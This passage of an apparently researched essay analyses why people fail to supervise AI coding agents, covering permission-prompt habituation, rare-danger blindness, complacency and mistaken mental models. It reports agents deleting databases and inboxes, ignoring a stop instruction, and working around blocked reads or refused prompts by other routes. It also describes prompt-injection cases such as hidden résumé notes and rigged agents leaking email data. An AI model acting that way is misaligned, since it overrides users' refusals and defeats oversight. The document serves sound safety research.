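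Agent permission prompts seem likely to produce this effect. A request to run tests and a request to delete shared branches can appear in the same box with the same options, with only the text of the command differing. Users may have dismissed that box hundreds of times before they first see a dangerous request in it.

### What browser users did, in the laboratory and at home

Early research on browser warnings suggested that almost no one paid attention to them. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) studied certificate warnings, which tell users that the browser can't verify a site's identity or encryption. According to the review of earlier work in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 100 laboratory participants saw these warnings while looking up information. On their own bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through, compared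 with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a redesigned warning. On a university library's site, where an attacker would have had less to steal, the rates were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3.

Even in 2009, the response depended a good deal on which warning people saw. The small differences between the bank and the library are more discouraging, because a user who weighed the risk should have been much more careful with the bank. Vance and colleagues report that participants in this study remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the level of risk had changed.

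Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did on their own computers. Over about two months in 2013, they recorded 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

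For five of the six warnings, most users turned back, so people don't inevitably ignore security warnings. The range also suggests that a warning's design matters a great deal, though the size of its effect is hard to measure. The Firefox and Chrome certificate warnings differed in wording and imagery (Firefox's showed a policeman), but the browsers also differed in how often they warned. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. The same choices would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

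Chrome also prevented users from bypassing certificate warnings on some important sites, which removed cases where users would probably have been cautious. This could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. Even allowing for this, Akhawe and Felt suspected that Chrome's repeated warnings had reduced users' attention.

Chrome users clicked through the more common certificate warnings more often and more quickly, as habituation predicts. Untrusted issuers caused 56% of certificate errors. Users clicked through 82% of these warnings, and about half of those click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused about 18% of errors. Users clicked through 57% of these warnings, and half of those click-throughs came within 2.7 seconds. Sensible users could also produce this pattern if they kept returning to a trusted site with a permanently faulty certificate.

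Agent users see prompts much more often than browser users see security warnings. Chrome recorded 16.7 million certificate warnings on 4.5 million installations in about five weeks, an average of fewer than four for each installation that showed any. Someone who runs a coding agent all day might see a hundred permission prompts.

### Anthropic's planted command

The most direct evidence about agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, which contained none of their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's response. The displayed command never ran, so approving it did no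 harm.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic review blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that automatic review blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it let through.

| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
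| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check after automatic review. They caught about 15% of the commands that automatic review blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the missed commands instead of 6. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

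Anthropic also found that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the performance of automatic review stayed flat. Habituation research predicts this decline among testers.

About 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts in that session. If the approval rate had stayed at that level, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, so repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure.

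The rest needs another explanation. Years of similar dialogs may have already habituated the testers, which would be a large-scale case of habituation spreading from one prompt to another. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage, or they may not have understood the command. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers in its text but developers in its chart, which leaves some doubt about how easily they could read a shell command. In the phone experiment, by contrast, students who had just passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions at first refused 87% of the risky apps.

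### How far to trust the numbers

The refusal rate of about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts comes from a limited number of people. Anthropic doesn't report the size of this group, but if no group had a rate above 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% means that it included at most about 28% of testers. That is fewer than 300 people and no more than about 15 refusals. The group's true rate could easily be 3% or 8%, though a fall from 17% is unlikely to be chance.

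Whether the prompts caused the fall is less certain. In the Batman experiment, the researchers assigned the position of the warning at random. Anthropic says only that the swap came partway through each session. If it didn't assign the position at random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been different from the start. For example, testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they would be overrepresented among those who had seen many. Long sessions also bring tiredness and growing trust in the agent. Anthropic reports no equivalent of the yellow duck to show whether testers late in a session still responded normally to something new.

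The size of the fall is at least plausible. In the phone experiment's statistical model, each additional warning of the unchanging design lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%, which would reduce them to about a quarter of their starting value after 50 warnings. In Anthropic's experiment, the odds of refusal fell from roughly 1:5 to 1:19, which is also a fall to about a quarter. Some of this agreement must be coincidence, since the students in the phone experiment saw 50 warnings over about two weeks, with rests between days, and Anthropic's testers saw theirs in one session.

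Earlier experiments with ordinary dialogs produced similar results. Vance and colleagues summarise a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which participants answered the same dialog many times in quick succession. When its contents then changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. These experiments measured whether people spotted a change, not whether they refused something dangerous, but Anthropic's result is consistent with this work by researchers who, unlike Anthropic, had no automatic reviewer to promote.

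The artificial setting probably made Anthropic's testers more careless than real users. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study in which 53% of all participants clicked through a certificate warning, but only 36% of those entering their own passwords did. In a later study that repeated Sunshine's design, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers, too, were working on someone else's project, and a developer whose own database was at risk would presumably look more carefully.

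Other features of the experiment lowered the 13.6% figure instead. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which can make people more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistake may look ordinary. On balance, 13.6% is probably too low for users working on their own projects, but nobody has measured by how much.

Anthropic was also testing its own replacement for the prompts. An outside vendor recorded the responses, which helps, but independent researchers haven't repeated the study. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the automatic reviewer refused in this experiment, which matters because a useless reviewer that blocked everything would still catch 100% of the dangerous commands. Still, a good deal of bias would not close the gap. If real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate,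 they would catch about 41%, less than half of what automatic review caught.

### Rest and resemblance

Nobody has yet tested whether agent users recover their attention after a rest. Anthropic reports changes within a session, but not what happens when the same people return the next morning. The scanner experiment is the closest guide for heavy users, because its participants saw 160 warnings a day. If its results carry over, users would regain some of their lost attention overnight, but less of it after several days of prompts. An experimenter could check this by randomly assigning users to see a planted dangerous command either among the last prompts of one day or among the first of the next.

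Studies of agents also haven't tested whether habituation to one prompt spreads to similar ones, though Anthropic's experiment comes close. The planted command was new to the testers but the box was familiar, so their catch rate may have fallen partly because habituation to harmless prompts spread to a dangerous one. Showing this would require a comparison group that saw the same command late in the session in a different-looking box. If that group caught no more of the dangerous commands, the prompt's familiar look would not be the main problem.

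## Rare dangers and growing trust in the agent

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw near the start of a session, which repetition within the session can't explain. They may have missed the danger because such commands are rare. People who seldom encounter a target are more likely to miss it when it appears, even if they are rested and looking for it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

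### How rarity changes people's answers

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search simulated baggage images for a target. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes these results and lists later studies that found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

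This differs from losing concentration during a long watch. Experiments on long watches usually use brief signals, which an observer can miss by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images stay on the screen until the expert moves on. Permission prompts also stay on the screen until the user responds.

Knowing the odds doesn't prevent the effect either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, knowing what share of each batch was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. The majority verdict of seven students was slightly worse, because they all leaned towards the same answer.

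Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such errors, separates the reader's sensitivity from their response threshold, which both affect the miss rate. Suppose the reader scores each command by how dangerous it seems. Harmful commands score higher on average, but some look ordinary, and some harmless ones look alarming. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, which reflects how well the reader can tell harmful commands from harmless ones. The response threshold is the score at which the reader refuses a command. A reader who raises the threshold stops fewer harmless commands but misses more harmful ones.

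In the simplest version, both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless commands and on $d'$ for harmful ones. If a share $h$ of commands is harmful, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-h}{h} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false stop}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

If half of all commands are harmful, the best threshold for a reader with a sensitivity of 2 who treats both errors as equally bad is 1, which catches 84% of the harmful commands and stops 16% of the harmless ones. If 1% are harmful, the best threshold rises to 3.3, and the reader catches only about 10% of them. The reader can still recognise danger as well as before, and answering "safe" almost every time does produce the fewest mistakes. That policy is bad only because a miss usually does far more harm than a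 false stop. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold when 1% of commands are harmful is 1 again.

Experiments on baggage screening mostly fit a change in threshold, meaning that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people facing rare targets found fewer of them, raised fewer false alarms and gave "absent" answers faster. Later eye-tracking studies found that people also looked at fewer objects in each image, so they were searching less too. Someone who reads only the first few words of a long command is doing something similar.

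The low prevalence effect is smaller when the danger is obvious, but it still occurs. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* found that people missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare.

The evidence is weaker for security decisions. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20%. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell faster as attacks became rarer. But the sample was 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). If the groups were equal, 11 people saw three attacks each at the lowest rate, so the 1% result depends on about 33 decisions. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the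 effect with real emails at rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference in misses, sensitivity or threshold. The effect is well established for visual search, but it's uncertain how strongly it applies to reading text.

### What users learn from stopping an agent

Agent users have to learn the odds from experience. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for harmful actions. The user stops 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of the harmless ones, roughly the share of prompts that Claude Code users reject.

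| | 10 harmful in 1,000 | 1 harmful in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions stopped | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 29.7 | 30.0 |
| Share of stops that were justified | 1 in 23 | 1 in 221 |
| The same share if the user caught every harmful action | 1 in 4 | 1 in 31 |

With 10 harmful actions, the user stops the agent about 31 times and is right once or twice. With only one, the user would see more than 7,000 prompts, on average, for each justified stop. At that rate, even a user who caught every harmful action would find about 30 of every 31 stops unnecessary. Some of the 3% are changes of mind, which users wouldn't count as mistakes, but users will learn from many of the others that stopping the agent is usually an error.

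Users also get clearer feedback about false stops than about justified ones. A false stop stalls the work, and the user soon finds out why the agent needed the command, but nothing happens after a justified stop, so the user may never learn what the command would have done.

This lesson can push a user's threshold for stopping actions too high. Under the bell-curve model, stopping 13.6% of harmful and 3% of harmless actions implies a sensitivity of about 0.78. A user with that sensitivity could catch 30% of harmful actions by becoming more suspicious, but would then stop nearly 10% of harmless ones. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, each additional catch comes with about 400 more false stops. At a minute each and $60 an hour, those stops cost $400, which is worth paying to prevent a $5,000 loss, but the user would experience them as 400 pointless interruptions.

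### Why users may watch a better agent less closely

Automation complacency means failing to check an automated system properly because it usually works. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. That describes most agent use, since people delegate a job so they can do something else. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley listed workload and a system's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

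Users may therefore check an agent less as it improves, but they won't necessarily be worse off. If a user who catches 13.6% of harmful actions stops checking, a new version that proposes 13.6% fewer of them offsets the loss. For a user who catches 90%, harmful actions would have to become ten times rarer. So complacency does the most damage where human review was working well, such as on a small team that reads every change to its production database.

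Even when a good record makes it reasonable to trust an agent, users can trust it more than the record supports. A user who has approved 1,000 prompts without harm can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about 1 in 330. With $5,000 at stake, careful reading can be worth the time at any harm rate above 1 in 30,000. To show that the rate is lower than that, the user would need about 90,000 harmless prompts, or 900 working days at 100 a day, which is more experience than anyone has with one version of an agent.

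Sawyer and Hancock describe a related "prevalence paradox," in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automated filters remove more of them. This needn't apply to automatic review of agents, because a reviewer can approve ordinary actions and send only suspicious ones to the user, whereas an email filter removes the suspicious messages and leaves the ordinary ones. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats with automatic review are interrupted at all. Harmful requests should be more common among those interruptions than among ordinary approval prompts, although the user never sees the ones the reviewer wrongly approves.

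### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The best data on how supervision changes with experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

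Anthropic also found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

One reading is that users stop checking individual actions because nothing has gone wrong, and a 9% interruption rate means that more than nine turns in ten run without intervention. Anthropic prefers another reading, in which experienced users move from approving every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. These users interrupt more often, which they presumably would not do if they had stopped paying attention. A month later, when it introduced automatic review, Anthropic said that users who keep the prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Both accounts could be right, since one concerns users who monitor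 the agent and the other concerns users who approve each action.

Some later evidence suggests that users' growing trust in agents is sensible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and rates how well each user seemed to understand the task. An expert's prompt led to about 12 agent actions, and a novice's led to 5. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. People who delegate more are therefore often good at getting the agent back on course. But the ratings measure knowledge of the subject, not experience with Claude Code, and the success rates don't show whether users prevented harm.

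The reasons for interrupting are less encouraging, because most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five published reasons was stopping a dangerous action, although the list is incomplete and some corrections may have prevented harm.

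The rise from 5% to 9% also has explanations that don't involve closer monitoring:

- Experienced users may set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt. If new users' turns contained 5 actions and experienced users' turns 12, like those of novices and experts in the later study, interruptions would fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133.
- Users who approve each action can refuse at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. This probably contributes, but it would explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21% of turns under auto-approval and 1% under manual approval, assuming equal numbers of turns per session.
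- The most experienced group may have been different from the start. To reach 750 sessions in the five months before publication, someone had to average about five a day.

Anthropic mentions harder tasks and notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the growth in auto-approval may just be users finding the setting they wanted.

For some actions, even attentive monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval. A user who approves each command can refuse a harmful one before it runs, while a user who monitors has to notice it in time to stop it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 1 in 1,000 had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch a terminal for that long. Even most people who were watching would not have had time to stop the coding agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. Anthropic estimates that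 0.8% of agent actions on its public programming interface are irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

Researchers could separate the two readings by following the same users over time and planting a simulated harmful action in sessions that run without approval prompts. If users have sensibly shifted to monitoring, they should interrupt the planted action at least as often and as quickly as they did when they were new. They should also interrupt risky turns more than harmless ones and reserve auto-approval for sandboxes or work they can restore. If they have become less vigilant, more of the planted actions will run to completion as they gain experience. Anthropic may already have the data to check part of this by comparing interruption rates in sessions its safety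 pipeline flagged with those in ordinary sessions.

### Planted test cases

If people miss harmful prompts because they are rare, making them more common should help. An agent product could occasionally show a fake harmful request that never runs, then tell the user whether they caught it. If people miss harmful prompts because of habituation instead, there is no reason to expect this to help, because the fake request just shows them the same familiar prompt again.

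Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find rare targets, including pairing searchers and making them answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each target appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary trials. The researchers then added 50 planted targets, 80% of them the same letter. Detection of that letter in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, the change from 66.9% to 69.9% was not statistically significant. Planting the more common letter helped even when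 students received no feedback, so Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the target seeming more common.

In another of their experiments, planting targets did not help people find a letter that was never among them. This is a serious limitation for agents, because harmful actions vary so much. A user who has practised on planted deletions may be no better at noticing a command that uploads private files. But people might learn to notice a broad category, such as "commands that affect other people's data", and a letter search can't test that.

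False alarms could be another drawback. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images came with feedback, and the researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of those were cancerous. Of the images without feedback, 20% were cancerous in both conditions. The 50% feedback reduced misses on these images but increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for calling an image cancerous would. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their students made so few false alarms that a small change in threshold would have been hard to detect.

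Airports already use planted cases through Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data is classified. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. A second person checking is a demanding comparison, so planted cases might still help someone who works alone, as most agent users do.

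Phishing exercises are the closest equivalent in computer security. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports laboratory research in which more frequent phishing emails during training affected both how well people told phishing from legitimate emails and how readily they called an email phishing. Detailed feedback also helped. Large workplace trials of phishing training have found little benefit, but they barely test the effect of frequency, because one simulated attack a month among 1,000 ordinary emails hardly changes how common phishing seems.

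Agent products would face the same problem of quantity. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a user sees 100 prompts a day, raising the harmful share to 10% would take 110 planted prompts per 1,000 real ones, or about 11 a day. Even at 10%, Epping and colleagues' students still missed half of the cancerous cells. Raising the share to 1% would take nine per 1,000, or about one a day. Most users would probably tolerate that, but nobody has tested whether it is enough to change what they notice.

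## What users believe an agent can do wrong

Planted test cases can prepare users only for the dangers they include. For other dangers, users depend on their mental model of the agent, their working idea of how it behaves and what could go wrong. Someone whose mental model leaves out a danger has no reason to take precautions against it, even easy ones, and may read a harmful request carefully without seeing a problem.

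### Viruses, hackers and the advice people dismiss

For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed 33 home computer users about threats to their machines. He identified eight folk models, which are beliefs that guide people's decisions whether or not they are accurate. Four were about viruses. Some people knew only that viruses were bad, while others thought of them as buggy software, pranks or tools for crime. The other four were about hackers, whom people imagined as young show-offs, burglars who break into any computer they can, criminals who only go after "big fish", or contractors who steal large databases for other criminals.

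Wash then worked out which common expert advice would make sense to someone who held each model. People who think a virus is a buggy program that does nothing until they install it will be careful about downloads but see little need for antivirus software. People who expect pranksters to delete their files have a reason to keep backups, but backups won't help against a thief who copies bank details. And people who think hackers only target the rich or important will assume that most advice about hackers isn't meant for them.

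Each of these decisions is reasonable if the belief behind it is true. Herley argues that users weigh the effort of a precaution against the harm it prevents. They estimate that harm using their mental model, so they assume no harm from any danger the model leaves out. Wash gives the example of botnets, networks of hijacked home computers that criminals use against other people. Botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in the folk models, so many users take no steps against them.

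Interviews can show that a belief exists, but not how common it is or whether it affects behaviour. *Too Much Knowledge?* (Wash and Rader, 2015) surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users. Many had only weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say they took precautions. Beliefs may therefore lead people to take precautions, but an interest in computers could produce both, and taking precautions may also make beliefs firmer.

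Wash and Rader (2011) argue in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that users can make good decisions even when their model of the technology is wrong. Someone who pictures an attacker as a burglar trying every door on the street misunderstands how most attacks work, but still has a good reason to choose a strong password.

### Three dangers and three ways to picture an agent

Agents can do harm through honest mistakes, overreach or prompt injection. In an honest mistake, the agent pursues the right goal with the wrong action. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which is also command-line shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. An agent can overreach, doing more than the user asked, without exceeding the access the user granted. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and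 asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions for the agent in content it will process. For example, a job applicant might hide a note in a résumé telling a hiring agent to favour them.

In the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent's action didn't match what the user wanted in 130 of 290 cases. Prompt injection contributed to 21, though victims are probably less likely to notice and report an injection.

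People often understand a new technology by comparing it to something familiar. The table lists three comparisons that users seem likely to make for agents, with the behaviour and blind spots that would follow from each. The table is an inference from how agents fail, and nobody seems to have tested whether users make these comparisons or act on them in this way.

| The user pictures the agent as | The user will probably | The user may not expect |
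| --- | --- | --- |
| An obedient tool | Word requests precisely and treat instructions as settings | Overreach, or obedience to instructions in a document |
| A careful employee | Explain the goal and check the finished work | Mistakes no competent person would make, or rules forgotten partway through a job |
| An ordinary app | Choose a reputable company and grant permissions once | Behaviour that changes with each task and with whatever the agent reads |

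Some of what users say fits these descriptions. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Trusting the vendor is a sensible way to choose an app, but even a reputable vendor can't vouch for every web page its agent will read.

Users would take better precautions if they pictured the agent as a capable stranger who believes every note they find. This picture is also inaccurate, but it would give users a reason to limit the agent's access and keep passwords away from it.

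Users may have trouble learning what an agent can do wrong, and how to prevent it, from what they hear about security. *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information* (Rader and Wash, 2015) found that advice from peers usually focuses on who carries out attacks, expert advice on how attacks work, and news on the consequences. If the same is true of agents, someone who relies on the news will learn that an agent can delete a database but not which setting would have prevented it. Such news can still have some effect. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious.

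### Telling an agent no and stopping it

Thinking of an agent as an obedient tool is especially risky when users rely on an instruction to protect something valuable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

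An instruction like this becomes part of the text that the language model reads before it writes each tool call. The model will often follow it, but it can't block a tool call. If the model writes a call to delete a message and the settings allow it, the surrounding software deletes the message. An enforced limit applies after the model has written the call, so it can prevent the deletion even when the model doesn't follow the instruction. The software can refuse to run the call, or the email service can give the agent an account that isn't allowed to delete anything.

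Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model had not followed explicit instructions. The model ignored the instructions in 38 of these reports, and in 28 the instructions were no longer in the text it could read, because the software had condensed a long session to make room. Some reports involved both problems. A model that followed instructions more reliably would not solve the second problem by itself, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has. Users who think of an agent as a careful employee are unlikely to expect it to lose a rule they gave it at the start of a job.

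Users can't easily tell an instruction to the model from an enforced limit. A line in a project file that forbids deleting emails sounds as firm as a setting that blocks deletion, but it is only an instruction. Even enforced limits can cover less than users expect. In several of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the software blocked the agent from opening a file with its built-in reading tool, so the agent printed the contents with an ordinary command.

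Refusing a permission prompt can mislead users in the same way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Agents normally look for alternatives when they can't run a command, which is often useful. But a user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean that the agent should not get the password at all, while the software blocks only that command.

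### Few people notice a manipulated agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people can recognise a compromised agent. The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI agents often, and gave each three tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or answering emails. The researchers had rigged every agent. In the email task, the agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

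Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants said they were confident they could spot problems with AI. Among those who had received only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether anything was unusual. Only 2.7% of all participants correctly described the attack.

Li and colleagues argue that once people delegate a task, they ask whether it is done instead of whether it is safe. One participant trusted the AI to get the logic right and checked only for simple syntax errors. That check won't catch an agent that is following someone else's instructions, though it would be a reasonable way to review a competent colleague's code.

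Mistaken beliefs are only part of the explanation, because some attacks left almost no visible sign. In the travel task, the attacker altered the description of one of the agent's tools so that the agent inflated a competitor's price. The participant saw a tidy comparison with one wrong number and could have found the error only by looking up the price elsewhere. The study therefore shows that feeling confident doesn't protect people, but not how many would have caught the attacks if they had known about prompt injection.

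The percentages are also less precise than they look. Li and colleagues give two sets of sizes for the groups that saw different warnings, so 8.6% could represent about 9 people or about 16. They also report that technical experts did worse than other participants, which they call the "expert's paradox". But in the disclaimer group, the difference between about 5 of 69 experts and 11 of 114 others could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that technical expertise didn't noticeably help.

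Participants rated the manipulated medical report as the most serious attack, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed a problem in only 7.3% of cases. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people recognise a risk without acting on it. However, participants gave these ratings after the tasks, so they may not have been thinking about the danger while they worked.

### What software practitioners say they understand

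People who build software should understand agents better than most users do, and many believe they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 practitioners, conducted between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115. Of those surveyed, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, 24.3% said they partly understood, and 0.9% said they didn't understand at all. Yet 62.6% doubted that agents were taking the actions they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 had this doubt despite saying they fully understood their agents.

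The two answers can be consistent, because a developer may understand the finished code well and still distrust the agent's account of how it wrote that code. The interviews support this reading. One practitioner understood the output and anything else they could observe, but not what happened "under the hood". Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, which suggests that people are less sure when they explain an answer than when they pick one from a list.

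Of the 107 respondents who went on to the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. In a separate question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

These answers are consistent with the 93% approval rate that *Let the Agent Do It?* cites for Claude Code users, since careful readers also approve nearly everything when nearly every prompt is harmless. They are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's planted-command test, in which testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If nearly half of the testers had read each prompt carefully, and careful reading exposed the danger, the testers as a group would have refused nearly half of the planted commands.

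One possible explanation is that the survey respondents cared more about permissions than the paid testers did, since they were volunteers, many of them from professional networks and online forums. Respondents may also have overestimated how carefully they read, or they may read carefully without recognising what a command would do. Phone users have exaggerated their caution before. In a 2011 survey of Android users, 57% said they had decided against installing an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the people interviewed in a companion study could describe doing so.

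The answers also show which dangers practitioners have in mind:

- 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions.
- 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it.
- 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data.
- 56.1% would never grant full administrative control of the machine.

These are sensible rules for limiting honest mistakes, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them. They are less useful against prompt injection, because hidden instructions reach the agent through what it reads. If the agent can also use the network, it may send out what it has read. Many respondents would keep sensitive data away from the agent. This limits what an attacker could steal, but an agent that reads a hostile web page could still do damage with its other access.

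### Android permissions and the meaning of a request

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and users could either accept the whole list or cancel. Many couldn't interpret these requests. (Android apps now ask for sensitive permissions while they are in use.) Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users of the old system and observed and interviewed another 25 for *Android Permissions* (2012).

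About 17% of participants in each study looked at the permissions when they installed an app. In the laboratory study, 42% did not know that the installation page listed permissions. The survey also asked people what three randomly chosen permissions allowed an app to do, and only 8 of 302 people (3%) answered all three correctly. A correct answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. Just over half of the answers included at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea of what a permission covered but did not know its limits.

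Part of the problem was the wording. Android placed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". When asked what this permission allowed, 35% of respondents correctly said that the app could place calls, but 32% thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. Other labels, such as "full Internet access", named a resource without explaining what an app might do with it.

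People also struggled to tell what an app could not do. Felt and colleagues asked the 25 laboratory participants to look at the permissions of an app they used and say whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine were right. One participant with some Android development experience got it wrong because he didn't know whether texting had its own permission. To rule something out, a user had to know the other permissions Android could have listed, and there were 134.

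People do much better when they know exactly which requests to refuse, as the students in Vance and colleagues' phone experiment did at first, though the threat of losing course credit probably helped too.

### Why a command hides its consequence

Permission prompts for coding agents are often harder to interpret than Android's permission list. Android had a fixed set of permissions with official descriptions, while an agent can compose a command that no one has written before. The prompt shows the command, but to judge it, the user has to work out which program will run, which files or services it will affect, and whether anyone can undo the result.

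Sometimes a permission prompt contains the information users need, but it is hard to extract. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part of the line that edits files in place. Accepting that offer would have let Codex make similar edits to other files without asking.

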